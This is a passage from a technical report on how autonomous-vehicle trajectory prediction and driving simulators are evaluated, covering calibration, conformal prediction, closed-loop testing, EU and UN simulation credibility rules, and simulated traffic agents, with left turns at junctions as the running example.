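| Negative log-likelihood | 5.8 | 5.1 |
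| Result | Crash | Waits |

Argoverse's probability penalty is meant to address this problem. It adds (1 − p)² to the final error, where p is the probability the model gave to the best path. The penalty can never exceed one metre, so it cannot outweigh Model A's advantage in position. It raises the score of DONUT, a real model, from 1.16 to 1.79, which means that DONUT's best path had an average probability between 21% and 37%.

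Log-likelihood measures how much probability the whole forecast gave to what happened. If path k has probability p_k and gives probability density f_k(y) to the true outcome y, the negative log-likelihood is −log Σ p_k f_k(y), and lower is better. It has no upper limit, so a model scores very badly if it gives almost no probability to something that then happens. The figures in the table assume that each path's final position has a spread (standard deviation) of one metre in each direction. With a spread of half a metre, Model A would again have the better score, 4.7 against 13.1, because the score combines errors in position with errors in probability. For a left turn, it is clearer to score the probability of "straight on" separately.

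### What averages hide

A low average error can hide a group of very bad forecasts. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that errors fell into a low group and a high group, with 5.9% to 42.3% of cases in the high group, depending on the model and dataset. The average does not show whether the high-error cases are parked cars pulling out or oncoming cars at junctions.

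In systems that predict directly from sensor data, minADE covers only the road users that the system detected. A system that misses a motorcycle entirely gets no penalty for it, and better perception can make the score worse. *Divide and Merge* (2025) improved a combined measure of detection and prediction by 8.1% for cars, but minADE for cars did not improve. One explanation is that the system had begun to detect distant or partly hidden cars, whose paths are harder to predict.

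### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if events that it gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. To check this, an evaluator groups forecasts by probability and counts how often the predicted events happened in each group. If Model A gives "straight on" a 2% probability in 1,000 separate encounters, about 20 of the cars should go straight on, and chance alone would rarely produce fewer than 11 or more than 29. If 150 do, the planner has been using a probability that is much too low.

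The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) found that motion prediction researchers had paid far less attention to calibration than to other work on uncertainty. *CoSel* (2026), a driving system that can share sensor data with other vehicles and roadside units, is an exception. The researchers tried 15 possible paths for the car at each of 5,962 moments from 22 simulated routes, and compared the predicted risk of each path with how often the car would have hit another road user.

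The system overestimated risk in the middle of the range. Paths with a predicted risk of 35% led to contact 24% of the time, and those with a predicted risk of 75% did so 57% of the time. At the low end, it dangerously underestimated risk. When the car relied on its own sensors, 7.1% of the paths with a predicted risk of zero led to contact with someone. Adding roadside sensors reduced this to 2.9%, so some of the error probably came from detection rather than forecasting.

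Expected calibration error, a common summary figure, averages the gap between predicted and observed frequencies over all forecasts. It was between 0.07 and 0.08 for *CoSel*'s risk estimates. An approval authority could not learn from that figure alone that the most serious errors were among the paths the system rated safest.

Evaluators also need to check how well a model separates cars that will turn from cars that will go straight, because calibration doesn't measure this. If 70% of oncoming cars at a junction go straight, a model that gives every car a 70% chance of doing so is perfectly calibrated there but gives the planner no way to identify the cars that will turn. Evaluators need to check both calibration and separation for each kind of manoeuvre.

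### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to draw a region that should contain the true position at a stated rate. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) sets out the standard method. The evaluator runs the model on K cases not used in training and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure rate ε, the radius of the region is the error at position (K + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 1,000 cases and a 10% failure rate, that is the 901st smallest error.

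This works for any model because a less accurate model gets a larger region. The guarantee requires the new case to come from the same traffic as the calibration cases, as if they had all been shuffled together.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applied the method to 49,787 nuScenes tracks, predicting positions with a formula that assumes constant speed and direction. The region needed a radius of 24 metres to cover 90% of positions six seconds ahead. That 90% was an average over possible calibration samples. In 1,000 repeated draws, only 55.4% of the samples produced a region that covered 90% of the remaining cases. Increasing the radius to 26.8 metres gave 90% coverage in nearly every draw.

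A learned model should need smaller regions, but they can still be too large to drive around. In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025), the average region at intersections grew from 303 to 1,312 square metres as the permitted failure rate fell from 20% to 5%. The larger area equals a square 36 metres on each side, and a planner that had to avoid it would rarely turn.

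A safety case for left turns would also need a failure rate far below 5%. The formula gives a finite region only if the number of calibration cases, K, is at least 1/ε − 1, where ε is the failure rate. A failure rate of one in 10,000 therefore requires at least 9,999 calibration cases, and one in a million requires at least 999,999.

#### When the traffic is different

The nuScenes experiment also shows that coverage can drop when new traffic differs from the calibration data. A region calibrated to cover 90% of vehicles driving straight covered only 66.9% of turning vehicles. A company could therefore truthfully report 90% coverage over all its driving while covering far fewer of the turns at junctions.

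Evaluators can enlarge the region to allow for a difference in traffic if they know how large the difference could be. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) gives one such correction. Calibrating for 95% coverage still guarantees 90% if at most 5% of the probability has moved to different outcomes, but no finite region guarantees 90% if 10% could have moved. In the nuScenes test, one correction raised coverage of turning vehicles to 91.8% with a radius of 31.1 metres. The researchers had to supply the size of the allowance, which is largely a guess for a city where the company has never driven.

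#### When the traffic reacts

A conformal region can also change the behaviour it is meant to cover. Suppose a company calibrates its model while the car drives assertively, then gives the planner wider safety margins. The car hesitates more, and other drivers respond by pulling out in front of it, a response that was not in the calibration data.

Binny and Dixit tested this in a simulation of vehicles crossing one another's paths. With three vehicles that all used conformal regions, the true positions fell outside the regions 40.4% of the time, against a target of 10%. With two vehicles, only 0.3% fell outside, against a target of 15%, and the car drove so cautiously that it sometimes got stuck. Repeatedly retraining the model and recalibrating the regions with the new behaviour reduced the three-vehicle figure to 7.1%. The simulation was small and simple, so the size of the effect on real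 roads is unknown, but the mechanism applies to any car that others can see and respond to.

The software also has to stay the same. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) assumes that the same procedure chooses the car's path in calibration and in use, so a company that retrains its model or changes its planner needs a new calibration. The paper calibrates on whole driving sessions because moments from one drive are too similar to count as independent cases.

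### Do better scores mean safer driving?

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether accurate predictors made a simulated car drive better. They trained the predictors on recordings from the simulator, then tested eight of them in the car, running 50 scenarios each with two planners. The surrounding traffic reacted to the car. Driving performance combined safety, speed and comfort, with safety measured by how often the car came within a metre of another road user.

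Average displacement error (ADE) on the recordings had no significant correlation with driving performance. With the more sophisticated planner, cars using predictors with larger errors even appeared to drive slightly better. ADE measured during the simulated drives was a much better guide to driving performance. Tran and colleagues attributed 77.0% of the mismatch for the simpler planner, and 70.3% for the more sophisticated one, to the fact that recorded traffic cannot respond to the car.

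Computing time also affected the driving scores. In real time, a constant-speed formula scored 0.753 and a neural network called HiVT scored 0.616, because the network took 24 milliseconds to run and the formula took one. With the simulator slowed to a thirtieth of real speed, the scores were almost equal, at 0.761 and 0.753. A benchmark that ignores computing time would not measure this effect.

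In 2025, Bouzidi and colleagues looked more closely at the planner, using 50 scenes from nuPlan, a large set of recorded drives with a simulator. In each scene, the automated car and another road user came into potential conflict. One planner used only the most likely predicted path, while a contingency planner prepared for several. "Mini" models are smaller versions of the same networks.

| Predictor | minADE in these scenes | Collisions, single-path planner | Collisions, contingency planner |
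|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0 m | 12% | 2% |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 16% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 14% | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 m | 10% | 4% |
| Simple motion formulas | 1.52–2.93 m | 18% | 4% |

Changing the planner reduced collisions for every predictor, while better prediction accuracy had no consistent effect. MTR-Mini did better than MTR with the contingency planner despite having 86% fewer parameters. But each scene counts for 2%, so the difference between collision rates of 8% and 2% is only three collisions. The other road users also repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, although Bouzidi and colleagues call the tests closed-loop because the car controlled its own path. With the contingency planner, the simple formulas clearly had the worst overall driving scores, so large differences in accuracy may matter even if differences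 of a few centimetres do not.

Some planners make poor use of the forecasts they receive. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) tested several planners that combine prediction and planning, and found that they did not drive better when given the true future movements of other road users. In one case, a car crossing an intersection hit a pedestrian when given the correct forecast but avoided the pedestrian when using its own inaccurate one. In a safety case, a company therefore has to show both how accurate the forecast is and how it affects the car's decisions.

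*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight driving systems on recorded traffic and in an interactive simulator. A combined score that included safety and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the simulator score, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The collision component alone had a correlation of 0.45, which could easily be chance with eight systems. The combined score predicts the simulator score much better than ADE does, but the simulator also penalizes slow driving, so a high correlation with its score does not necessarily mean a high correlation with safety.

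Developers can also train for the situations their own car creates. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (Yadav and Meisen, 2026) did this for a model that predicts the automated car's own path, using simulated traffic that partly reacted to the car. Collisions fell by up to 27.0% on nuScenes and 79.5% at dense intersections compared with ordinary training. The tests used replayed traffic, so they show that the car recovered better from its own errors but not how it would negotiate with a real driver. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review, recommends testing on both real recordings and reactive traffic because each covers a weakness of the other. The value of the reactive test depends on how realistic the simulated drivers are.

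### Weighting errors by their effect on the planner

A two-metre error in the predicted position of a car driving away from the junction is usually harmless, but the same error for an oncoming car can cause a crash. Tran and colleagues describe several earlier methods designed to account for this difference. One compares the plan the autonomous vehicle would make from its own perception with the plan it would make from the true situation. Another gives more weight to road users who cause the autonomous vehicle to react more strongly.

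When Tran and colleagues counted only road users who might affect the car's plan, the correlation between prediction accuracy and driving performance improved by 0.17 for one planner and 0.20 for the other. Measuring accuracy in traffic that reacts to the car improved the correlation by 0.77 and 1.16, so counting only relevant road users helps but cannot replace testing in reactive traffic.

A more direct approach is to score the planner's decision. The planner chooses an action using the forecast, and its regret is the cost of that action minus the cost of the best available action, given what the other road users did. In the six-path example, Model A's regret is nearly the full cost of a crash and Model B's is zero, which reverses their ranking by minFDE.

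Wang (2026), in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, showed that a planner's decisions can change even when every score for individual road users stays the same. A joint forecast might contain one future in which the automated car goes and cross traffic yields, and another in which the car waits and cross traffic goes. Wang removed these pairings but kept every path and each road user's probabilities. Across 1,400 Argoverse 2 scenarios, most of them at intersections, the planner's choice changed in 3.0% of cases, or 8.1% when it was set to be more sensitive to the pairings. Wang found no clear evidence that the new choices were better or worse, partly because the recorded traffic could not react to them.

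A practical drawback of regret is that each score applies to only one combination of predictor, planner and penalty settings. If a company lowers the penalty for waiting from 3 points to 1, Model A's 2% forecast no longer leads to a crash, and the model's score improves even though the model hasn't changed.

### New places and small changes in the input

A model is usually less accurate on datasets it was not trained on. Bouzidi and colleagues trained their predictors on four combined datasets and tested them on nuPlan, which they had kept out of training. MTR's minADE rose only from 0.60 to 0.64 metres, but it rose to 0.94 in the 50 scenes with potential conflicts. The harder scenes raised the error more than the change of dataset did, and a company that reports only its average for a new city could miss this. NuPlan also includes Boston and Singapore, which were in the training data, so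 the test only partly covered unfamiliar places.

When the constant-speed formula in the conformal experiment was transferred from Boston to Singapore, its 90th-percentile error barely changed, at 23.9 and 23.7 metres respectively. This is little evidence of how well learned models transfer, because the formula ignores the road and is unaffected by traffic keeping right in Boston and left in Singapore. A model that has learned from lanes and local driving habits can fail in more ways when those change. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, described testing across datasets as largely unexplored. The test junctions for a robotaxi should include at least one layout that the model has never seen.

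The same survey found that academic researchers also give too little attention to errors in detection, tracking and maps. A prediction model has to use slightly noisy positions to distinguish between very different manoeuvres. If an oncoming car is drifting between two lanes, a 20-centimetre shift in its recorded positions might change the most likely predicted path from straight on to a left turn.

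Forecasts can be unstable even in ordinary driving. Bouzidi and colleagues measured how much forecasts changed between time steps a tenth of a second apart. Autobot's forecasts changed about twice as much as MTR's, and the car drove noticeably worse with Autobot when it used the single-path planner. In one example, the predicted behaviour kept switching, and the car drove jerkily as the planner responded. Tran and colleagues had found only a weak link between forecast stability and driving quality, so the importance of stability probably depends on the planner.

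Random noise is a fairly weak test. An evaluator can instead search for the small change to a track that most increases the model's prediction error, while keeping the track physically possible and within the sensors' known error. For a left turn, the evaluator should record the largest drop in the probability of "straight on". If a shift of 20 centimetres can reduce that probability from 60% to 1%, the planner should not rely on the 1%. Such a search finds weaknesses but does not show how often they would occur in traffic. It also matters for security, because someone could deliberately drive so as to produce the misleading track.

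### Penalising rule violations at a Munich junction

Chao and colleagues tried to improve forecasts by adding traffic rules to the training of their Munich model. Their training formula adds two penalties to the usual squared error:

total = squared error + 0.1 × distance to the nearest lane centre + 0.05 × collision penalty

The two penalties are described as penalising violations of traffic rules, but neither uses traffic lights or priority. The lane penalty doesn't apply to a forecast that a car will run a red light while staying in the middle of its lane, but it does apply to a correct forecast that a pedestrian will be on the pavement.

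For predictions five seconds ahead, the two penalties together reduced average error from 2.84 to 2.27 metres and the average distance from a lane centre from 6.12 to 4.74 metres. Nearly all the benefit came from the lane penalty. The collision penalty compared positions measured from different starting points, so two cars on opposite sides of the junction could appear to overlap. Chao and colleagues acknowledge this fault and explain how to correct it.

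The paper's results for predictions two seconds ahead are contradictory. According to the text, the penalties reduced the error from 0.97 to 0.79 metres, but in the results table it rises from 0.55 to 0.94 metres. This range is important for a car deciding whether to turn, so the study cannot support a claim about that decision until someone resolves the discrepancy.

*Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) instead applied rules after prediction, checking six candidate paths from existing models against written rules. For one model, the main accuracy score improved by only 0.1% over about 25,000 road users. The rules may still be useful, because correcting a few forecasts at junctions could matter a great deal while barely changing the average. Neither study measured whether a car using the new forecasts drove more safely.

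### Which measures belong in a safety case

The most useful evidence is a count of wrong forecasts that would have changed what the car did. For the left turn, the miss rate in the earlier ISO/PAS 8800 example measures this. It is largely unrelated to the two-metre miss rate on leaderboards.

Calibration is essential if the planner multiplies harm by probability. The company should report it separately for low-probability events at junctions, because an average over all forecasts can look good while the 1% and 2% forecasts are badly wrong. Conformal coverage can support a safety margin if the company reports it by manoeuvre and repeats the calibration after each software change. The safety case should also state how much traffic can change before the guarantee fails, and the company has to monitor for that change after release.

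Displacement scores are still useful to engineers. A sudden rise in minFDE after retraining is an easy-to-check sign that something has broken, and a model with very large errors is probably not worth testing further. But a low minADE or minFDE should not count as direct evidence that a car is safe, and a gain of a few centimetres should not count at all.

Counting dangerous decisions also works for a network that makes no separate forecasts. On recorded traffic, though, the count is reliable only until the other driver would have reacted to the automated car.

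## What simulation must show and where it falls short

In a simulation, the other driver can react to the automated car, unlike a driver in a recording. A company can also run the same left turn thousands of times without putting anyone at risk. But a simulated driver's reactions depend on its software, so a turn may look safe only because the oncoming driver brakes sooner than a real one would.

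Both the EU and the UN rules therefore require a credibility assessment, a procedure for showing that a simulation is accurate enough for how its results will be used. The EU version covers physics, software and record-keeping in detail but contains almost nothing on how simulated drivers should behave.

### The EU credibility assessment

Annex III, Part 4 of the European Commission's 2022 regulation covers any simulation that a manufacturer uses to validate an ADS. The regulation calls the full set of simulation tools a toolchain and lists five properties to assess:

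- capability, meaning what the simulation can do and what risks come with using it;
- accuracy, or how well it reproduces the target data;
- correctness, or how sound its data and algorithms are;
- usability, which covers the training and experience that users need;
- fitness for purpose, given the ADS and its operational design domain (ODD).

Much of the work is record-keeping. The manufacturer must store every version of the toolchain used to produce certification data, trace each result to the version and set-up that produced it, and collect the evidence in a "simulation handbook". It must also show that the people who validate and use the simulation are competent. An awkwardly worded clause appears to stop the authority from overruling the manufacturer's judgement of their competence.

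The manufacturer then verifies the software, which means checking that it correctly implements its equations. Engineers look for combinations of inputs that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic, estimate rounding and similar errors, and vary the inputs to find which affect the results most.

Validation compares the simulation with the real world. The manufacturer chooses the scenarios and what to compare, such as detection rates, positions over time, time to collision (TTC) or the moment when braking begins. It also decides how closely the simulated and real results must match, and must justify that tolerance. The scenarios must cover as much of the relevant ODD as possible. Part 4 also requires a selection good enough to ensure that the toolchain works equally well in scenarios that the manufacturer did not use for validation. No set of tests can guarantee this, because a simulator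 that accurately reproduces left turns on dry asphalt may still be wrong about a left turn on wet cobbles.

The authority assesses the documents and may run physical tests of the complete toolchain. Because those tests are optional, it can accept a simulator based on the manufacturer's own comparison.

#### Uncertainty and limits on use

The manufacturer must estimate the uncertainty in the simulation's input data, parameters and model structure, and how much it could change the results. Suppose an automated car turns left when an oncoming car is 55 metres from the point where their paths cross, travelling at 50 km/h, and the simulated driver brakes at 3 m/s². With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the oncoming car stops two metres short of that point. With a reaction time of two seconds, it reaches the point at about 20 km/h. If the manufacturer ran only the first version, its finding that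 the oncoming car stops in time would depend on the reaction time it had assumed.

Part 4 distinguishes uncertainty that more knowledge could reduce from variation that would remain. Drivers' reaction times will always vary, but a company can find out how much they vary at a particular junction. The structure of the model matters more here than either, because both versions of the example assume that the driver brakes. Part 4 suggests comparing modelling approaches where possible, and a company could do that by simulating the same turn with two independently built traffic models.

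The assessment defines an "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the simulation. If the manufacturer has validated its toolchain only for oncoming traffic at up to 50 km/h, simulation results for 70 km/h fall outside the envelope. Where the results remain uncertain, the manufacturer has to add safety margins.

#### Simulated road users

Part 4 mentions "road user interaction" once, alongside the road network and the weather, as an example of what a model of the environment might include. The manufacturer may validate such submodels, or instead validate the vehicle, the sensors or the integrated system. The regulation covers closed-loop testing but does not specify how realistically simulated road users must respond to the ADS. The European Commission's 2026 amendment changed none of this.

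A company could therefore submit excellent evidence about tyres, brakes and lidar but very little about whether its simulated drivers yield as often as real ones. An authority could ask for more under the general duties to justify assumptions and quantify uncertainty, but its inspector would have to know that the traffic model was the weak point.

The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, includes technical guidance on credibility assessment in an appendix to its guide to the EU regulation. Starting in October 2022, the JRC and the Dutch vehicle authority tried out the procedure with Siemens, a software company, applying each step to automated valet parking. Valet parking is a good first exercise, but it involves slow cars and few of the negotiations that make a left turn hard to simulate.

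### The UN provisions

According to Connected Automated Driving, the UN rules require manufacturers to demonstrate the credibility of track and road tests as well as simulation. This is sensible, since a track test with an unrealistic dummy can also give misleading results.

The draft global technical regulation (GTR) requires much the same documents as the EU. According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, they must cover a toolchain's scope, limitations, assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical errors, and explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. The GTR sets no level of fidelity and requires only that quality be proportionate to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software, and so has an interest in describing simulation as compulsory. In June 2026, shortly before the vote, delegates received a proposal for a separate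 paragraph on documenting the scope and limitations of each toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

UN Regulation 185 adds a requirement on coverage, meaning how fully the tests represent the conditions the vehicle will meet. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, another vendor's article, quotes the relevant paragraphs. The safety case must give the "methodology, metrics, and targets" used to decide that coverage of the ODD is reasonable, and the assessor considers virtual, track and road tests together. The manufacturer can measure coverage by the scenarios it ran and by the driving skills the ADS showed in them.

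A simulation can have very high coverage without being realistic. For example, a company could simulate a left turn with every combination of oncoming speed, distance, weather and light, but make every simulated driver brake for the automated car, which real drivers do not always do.

London describes the GTR as stating what a manufacturer must demonstrate but not how, so the GTR gives no method for validating simulated drivers. London's list of what a simulation supplier should validate covers weather and lighting, sensors, and the objects in a scene. It includes vehicles and pedestrians as materials that reflect light, but it leaves out how simulated drivers behave.

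UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), which has material on simulation credibility frameworks, could fill the gap. Drafters have debated what assessors may do, and GlobalAutoRegs describes two proposals from April. SAE, an engineering society, proposed letting assessors request evidence on a situation they find missing from the manufacturer's tests. The European Commission proposed letting authorities run their own confirmatory tests virtually, provided that each test stays within the toolchain's scope and capability. An authority that uses the manufacturer's simulator for those tests also relies on the manufacturer's simulated drivers.

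Numerical pass marks for simulators exist elsewhere. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for consumers, accepts simulated results for some crash-avoidance tests. Its *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing v10* requires at least 75% of Euro NCAP's physical checks in each group of similar scenarios to match the simulation closely enough. Otherwise, Euro NCAP rejects the simulated results for that group. Setting a pass mark is easier for Euro NCAP than it would be for a robotaxi regulator, because the dummy car in a crash-avoidance test follows a script that the simulator only has to reproduce.

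### Replaying recorded traffic

The simplest source of simulated traffic is a recording. The software under test drives the automated car while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. Their behaviour is real, including oddities that no programmer would think to invent, and a replay of raw sensor data also includes real glare and gaps in detection.

Replay becomes unreliable when the tested car behaves differently from the recorded car. Suppose the recorded car waited for an oncoming car to pass, but a new version of the software turns two seconds earlier. The real oncoming driver might have slowed down, but the replayed car continues at 50 km/h and the simulator logs a collision. Engineers waste time on these false alarms, though they usually notice them.

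The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the recorded car edged forward and the oncoming driver braked for it. In the replay, the new software stays behind the line, but the oncoming driver still brakes. The software detects a slowing car and turns in front of it, and the test scores this as a well-judged gap. On the road, that driver would have kept going at full speed.

Some evaluators discard a run once the tested car strays too far from the recorded path. That works for lane keeping, but at a left turn, the decision to turn earlier than the recorded car did is what makes the tested car stray. Replay can still show whether that decision was reasonable given the information the software had at the time, but not how the turn would have ended.

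### Traffic that follows written rules

Rule-based traffic does react. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, which traffic researchers developed to study congestion. It calculates a driver's acceleration from the gap s to whatever is ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the speed the driver would like, a the maximum acceleration, and s* the gap the driver wants. With T the time gap that the driver likes to keep, b comfortable braking and Δv the speed difference from the object ahead:

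s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

where s₀ is the distance kept when stationary. An inspector can read these formulas and check every value, which nobody can do with a learned driver. The nuPlan simulator uses this model for its reactive traffic.

The model describes how a car follows another along a lane. Its basic form does not include priority, eye contact or guessing whether someone will turn, so a simulated oncoming driver may not react to the automated car until that car enters the driver's lane.

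The simulated driver then reacts unrealistically well. Suppose an automated car starts a left turn and stops for a pedestrian on the crossing, blocking the lane of an oncoming car that is 30 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h. With typical settings (a = 1 m/s², b = 3 m/s², T = 1.5 seconds, s₀ = 2 metres), the simulated driver immediately brakes at nearly 7 m/s² and stops in time. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react would have nine metres left and need to brake at more than 10 m/s², which most cars cannot do, so the simulator records hard braking in a case where a real driver would crash.

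Developers can give simulated drivers a reaction time, some inattention and rules for giving way. They must choose a number for each addition, and the simulated drivers will only behave in ways that someone thought to specify.

### Learned traffic agents

A learned traffic agent is a model trained on recordings to move a simulated road user as a person would. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the main public comparison of these agents, an annual contest. Entrants receive about one second of recorded traffic and generate 32 versions of the next eight seconds, moving every road user in the scene. The organisers then use the spread of the 32 versions to calculate how probable the real recording was in terms of speed, acceleration, distance to other road users, collisions, leaving the road and several other features. They combine the results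 into a realism score between 0 and 1.

Leading entries choose each road user's next short movement from a fixed set, much as a language model chooses the next word. *TrajTok* (2025) scored 0.7852 in the 2025 contest, and *SMART-R1* (2025) later reached 0.7858. The score is not a percentage of correct behaviour. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because people in the same situation do different things and the recording shows only one outcome.

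A high score is good evidence that a simulation of ordinary traffic is realistic, but much weaker evidence that a simulation of a dangerous left turn is. This is partly because each scene is simulated only 32 times. If one oncoming driver in 100 speeds up towards a turning car, an agent that matches this rate exactly has only a 28% chance of speeding up at least once in 32 simulations. An agent that never speeds up would lose very few points, and averaging over thousands of scenes would hide the loss.

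In the contest, each entrant's model also controls the automated car, along with all the other road users. In a safety test, a different driving system controls that car, and it may hesitate longer or creep further forward than any driver in the recordings. The realism score does not measure whether the other simulated road users still behave like people around such a car.

### Shared blind spots

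Developers can train the prediction model and the simulated traffic agents on the same recordings, and the two are often similar kinds of model. Waymo's prediction and traffic-agent contests, for example, both use its Open Motion Dataset. If the recordings lack some behaviour, the predictor does not learn to predict it and the agents do not produce it, so the car can pass the test without facing a behaviour it would have mispredicted.

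Suppose that at some junctions, 1% of oncoming drivers who signal a turn and slow down then go straight on. Both models have learned a figure of 0.1% from recordings made elsewhere. The planner pulls out in front of every oncoming car that signals and slows, and when the car goes straight on, one of the two drivers avoids the crash nine times out of ten.

| Per 100,000 oncoming cars that signal and slow | Simulation | Real road |
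|---|---|---|
| Cars the predictor expects to go straight | 100 | 100 |
| Cars that do go straight | 100 | 1,000 |
| Collisions | 10 | 100 |

In simulation, the predictor looks perfectly calibrated, and the collision rate is a tenth of the real one. Simulating ten million more turns would reduce the statistical uncertainty in that rate without correcting the error. Retraining the planner against the simulated agents would make matters worse, because it would learn that pulling out usually works.

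The test still has some value despite the shared data. In the example, the agents still go straight 100 times, and an engineer who looks at those runs will find that the planner fails to account for a possibility that it should. Simulation can expose that kind of mistake even when its estimate of how often the mistake occurs is badly wrong.

The best protection is to build or check the simulated agents with data that the predictor never used, preferably from other junctions and sensors. A camera on a pole, for example, records drivers whom a van would hide from the test car's sensors. The developer can then check whether the agents ever produce the cases that its predictor got wrong on the road. If they never do, more runs with those agents will not help, and the developer has to add the behaviour by hand.

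### Reconstructed crashes and the reference driver

Real crashes involving human drivers are another source of tests. Engineers use police reports and physical evidence to work out how each vehicle moved, then simulate the crash with the automated car in place of one of them. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to 72 fatal crashes in and around Chandler, Arizona. When Waymo's software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it prevented 82% of the crashes and made 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit it from behind.

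The perfect result for drivers who started the conflict is weak evidence of predictive ability, because many of them were speeding or running red lights, and software that obeys the law avoids those crashes without predicting anything. The 82% result is more informative, because the software had to notice that someone else was doing something wrong and respond in time.

To decide whether such a result is good enough, Waymo compares its software with a model of a driver who is "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict" (NIEON). The model starts to respond when the other road user's behaviour departs from what a driver would have expected. In a 2022 study of reconstructed fatal crashes, again with the car in the position of the driver who had to respond, Scanlon and colleagues found that NIEON would have prevented 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software 75%. The estimated reductions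 in the risk of serious injury were 84% and 93%.

No real driver watches the road that well, so the comparison is demanding. It also tests the whole car, whatever software is inside. But the study covered only a small number of crashes, so a few different outcomes could have changed the ranking, and Waymo ran the test on its own product. The result also depends on people's judgement of when the other driver's behaviour became surprising. Moving that moment by half a second changes the position of an oncoming car at 50 km/h by seven metres.

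In a reconstruction, the other vehicle normally repeats its original path whatever the automated car does, which is also the main weakness of replay. Reconstructions also cover only crashes that human drivers had. An automated car could cause new kinds of crash, for example by stopping halfway through a left turn because a forecast changed, and an archive of human crashes would include few of those.

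### Searching for rare conflicts

Most simulated left turns, like most real ones, are uneventful, so developers use search programs to find the dangerous ones. A program might vary an oncoming car's speed, distance and braking, keep the combinations that brought it closest to the automated car, and vary those again. This finds faults very efficiently, but it can also produce useless scenarios, such as an oncoming driver who deliberately swerves at the automated car, or a crash that nobody could have avoided. Limits on reasonably foreseeable behaviour, like those that developers set under IEEE 2846, help exclude such scenarios.

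A search on its own cannot measure how often dangerous cases occur in real traffic, because the program made them common. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each run by how often the case occurs in real traffic divided by how often the test included it. Suppose one oncoming driver in 10,000 suddenly speeds up during a left turn, and the tester makes this happen in half of 2,000 runs. Each of those runs has a weight of 1/5,000. If 50 of them end in collisions, and none of the ordinary runs do, the estimated rate is 50 × (1/5,000) ÷ 2,000, or one collision in 200,000 turns. Ordinary sampling would need millions of runs to find the same number of collisions.

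In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) combined this idea with simulated drivers trained to create conflicts at critical moments. They reported that their method sped up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

The weak point is the figure of one in 10,000, which has to come from real traffic. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the real collision rate is ten times the estimate, and the simulation would not reveal the error. The frequency of rare behaviour is also the hardest to estimate. A developer with recordings of 20,000 left turns would expect about two examples, but could easily find none or five.

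### Injecting perception errors

Many simulators give the driving software the exact position of every nearby road user. For example, Euro NCAP's *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing v09* allowed carmakers to assume perfect perception. Tests run this way don't show how a prediction model performs when a motorcycle disappears behind a van for half a second.

The experiment by Nascimento and colleagues, first posted in 2025 and described earlier, reintroduces such errors by editing the perception system's output. For instance, it simulates a blind region by removing every object in part of the scene, regardless of which fault might have caused the blindness. The test therefore works on cars with different sensors. Editing the output can also add phantom objects, which some earlier methods could not create because they only distorted objects already in the scene.

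Besides collisions, the experiment measured the smallest distance between the automated car and the nearest vehicle, because a car can lose most of its safety margin without hitting anything. The results show which errors matter most at that simulated junction. Estimating a collision rate for real streets would also require knowing how often each error occurs and how long it lasts. Nascimento and colleagues cite other researchers who have trained models on production data to generate errors with realistic timing.

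The same approach would work for forecasts. A tester could leave the oncoming car's position correct but cut the predicted probability that it goes straight on from 60% to 1%, then observe whether a separate safety check stops the turn. This would provide direct evidence for the speed check in the earlier worked example, whose one-in-100 figure was hard to support. The test would not work on a single network that produces no separate forecast to alter.

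### Generative world models

A generative world model produces the sensor data itself. It learns from driving video and creates new video that changes as the car steers and brakes. In February 2026, Waymo announced one that is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates matching camera and lidar data. Waymo can use it to change the car's route, the road layout or the weather, and to create scenes its fleet has rarely encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. *GAIA-2* (2025), from Wayve, generates video from several cameras at once and lets the user specify the positions of other vehicles.

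These models are most useful for systems that drive directly from camera images, which cannot use a simulator that supplies only a list of objects. They also let the simulated car leave the recorded route. Older methods rebuild a scene from recorded images, and the result tends to become distorted when the car moves far from where the cameras were.

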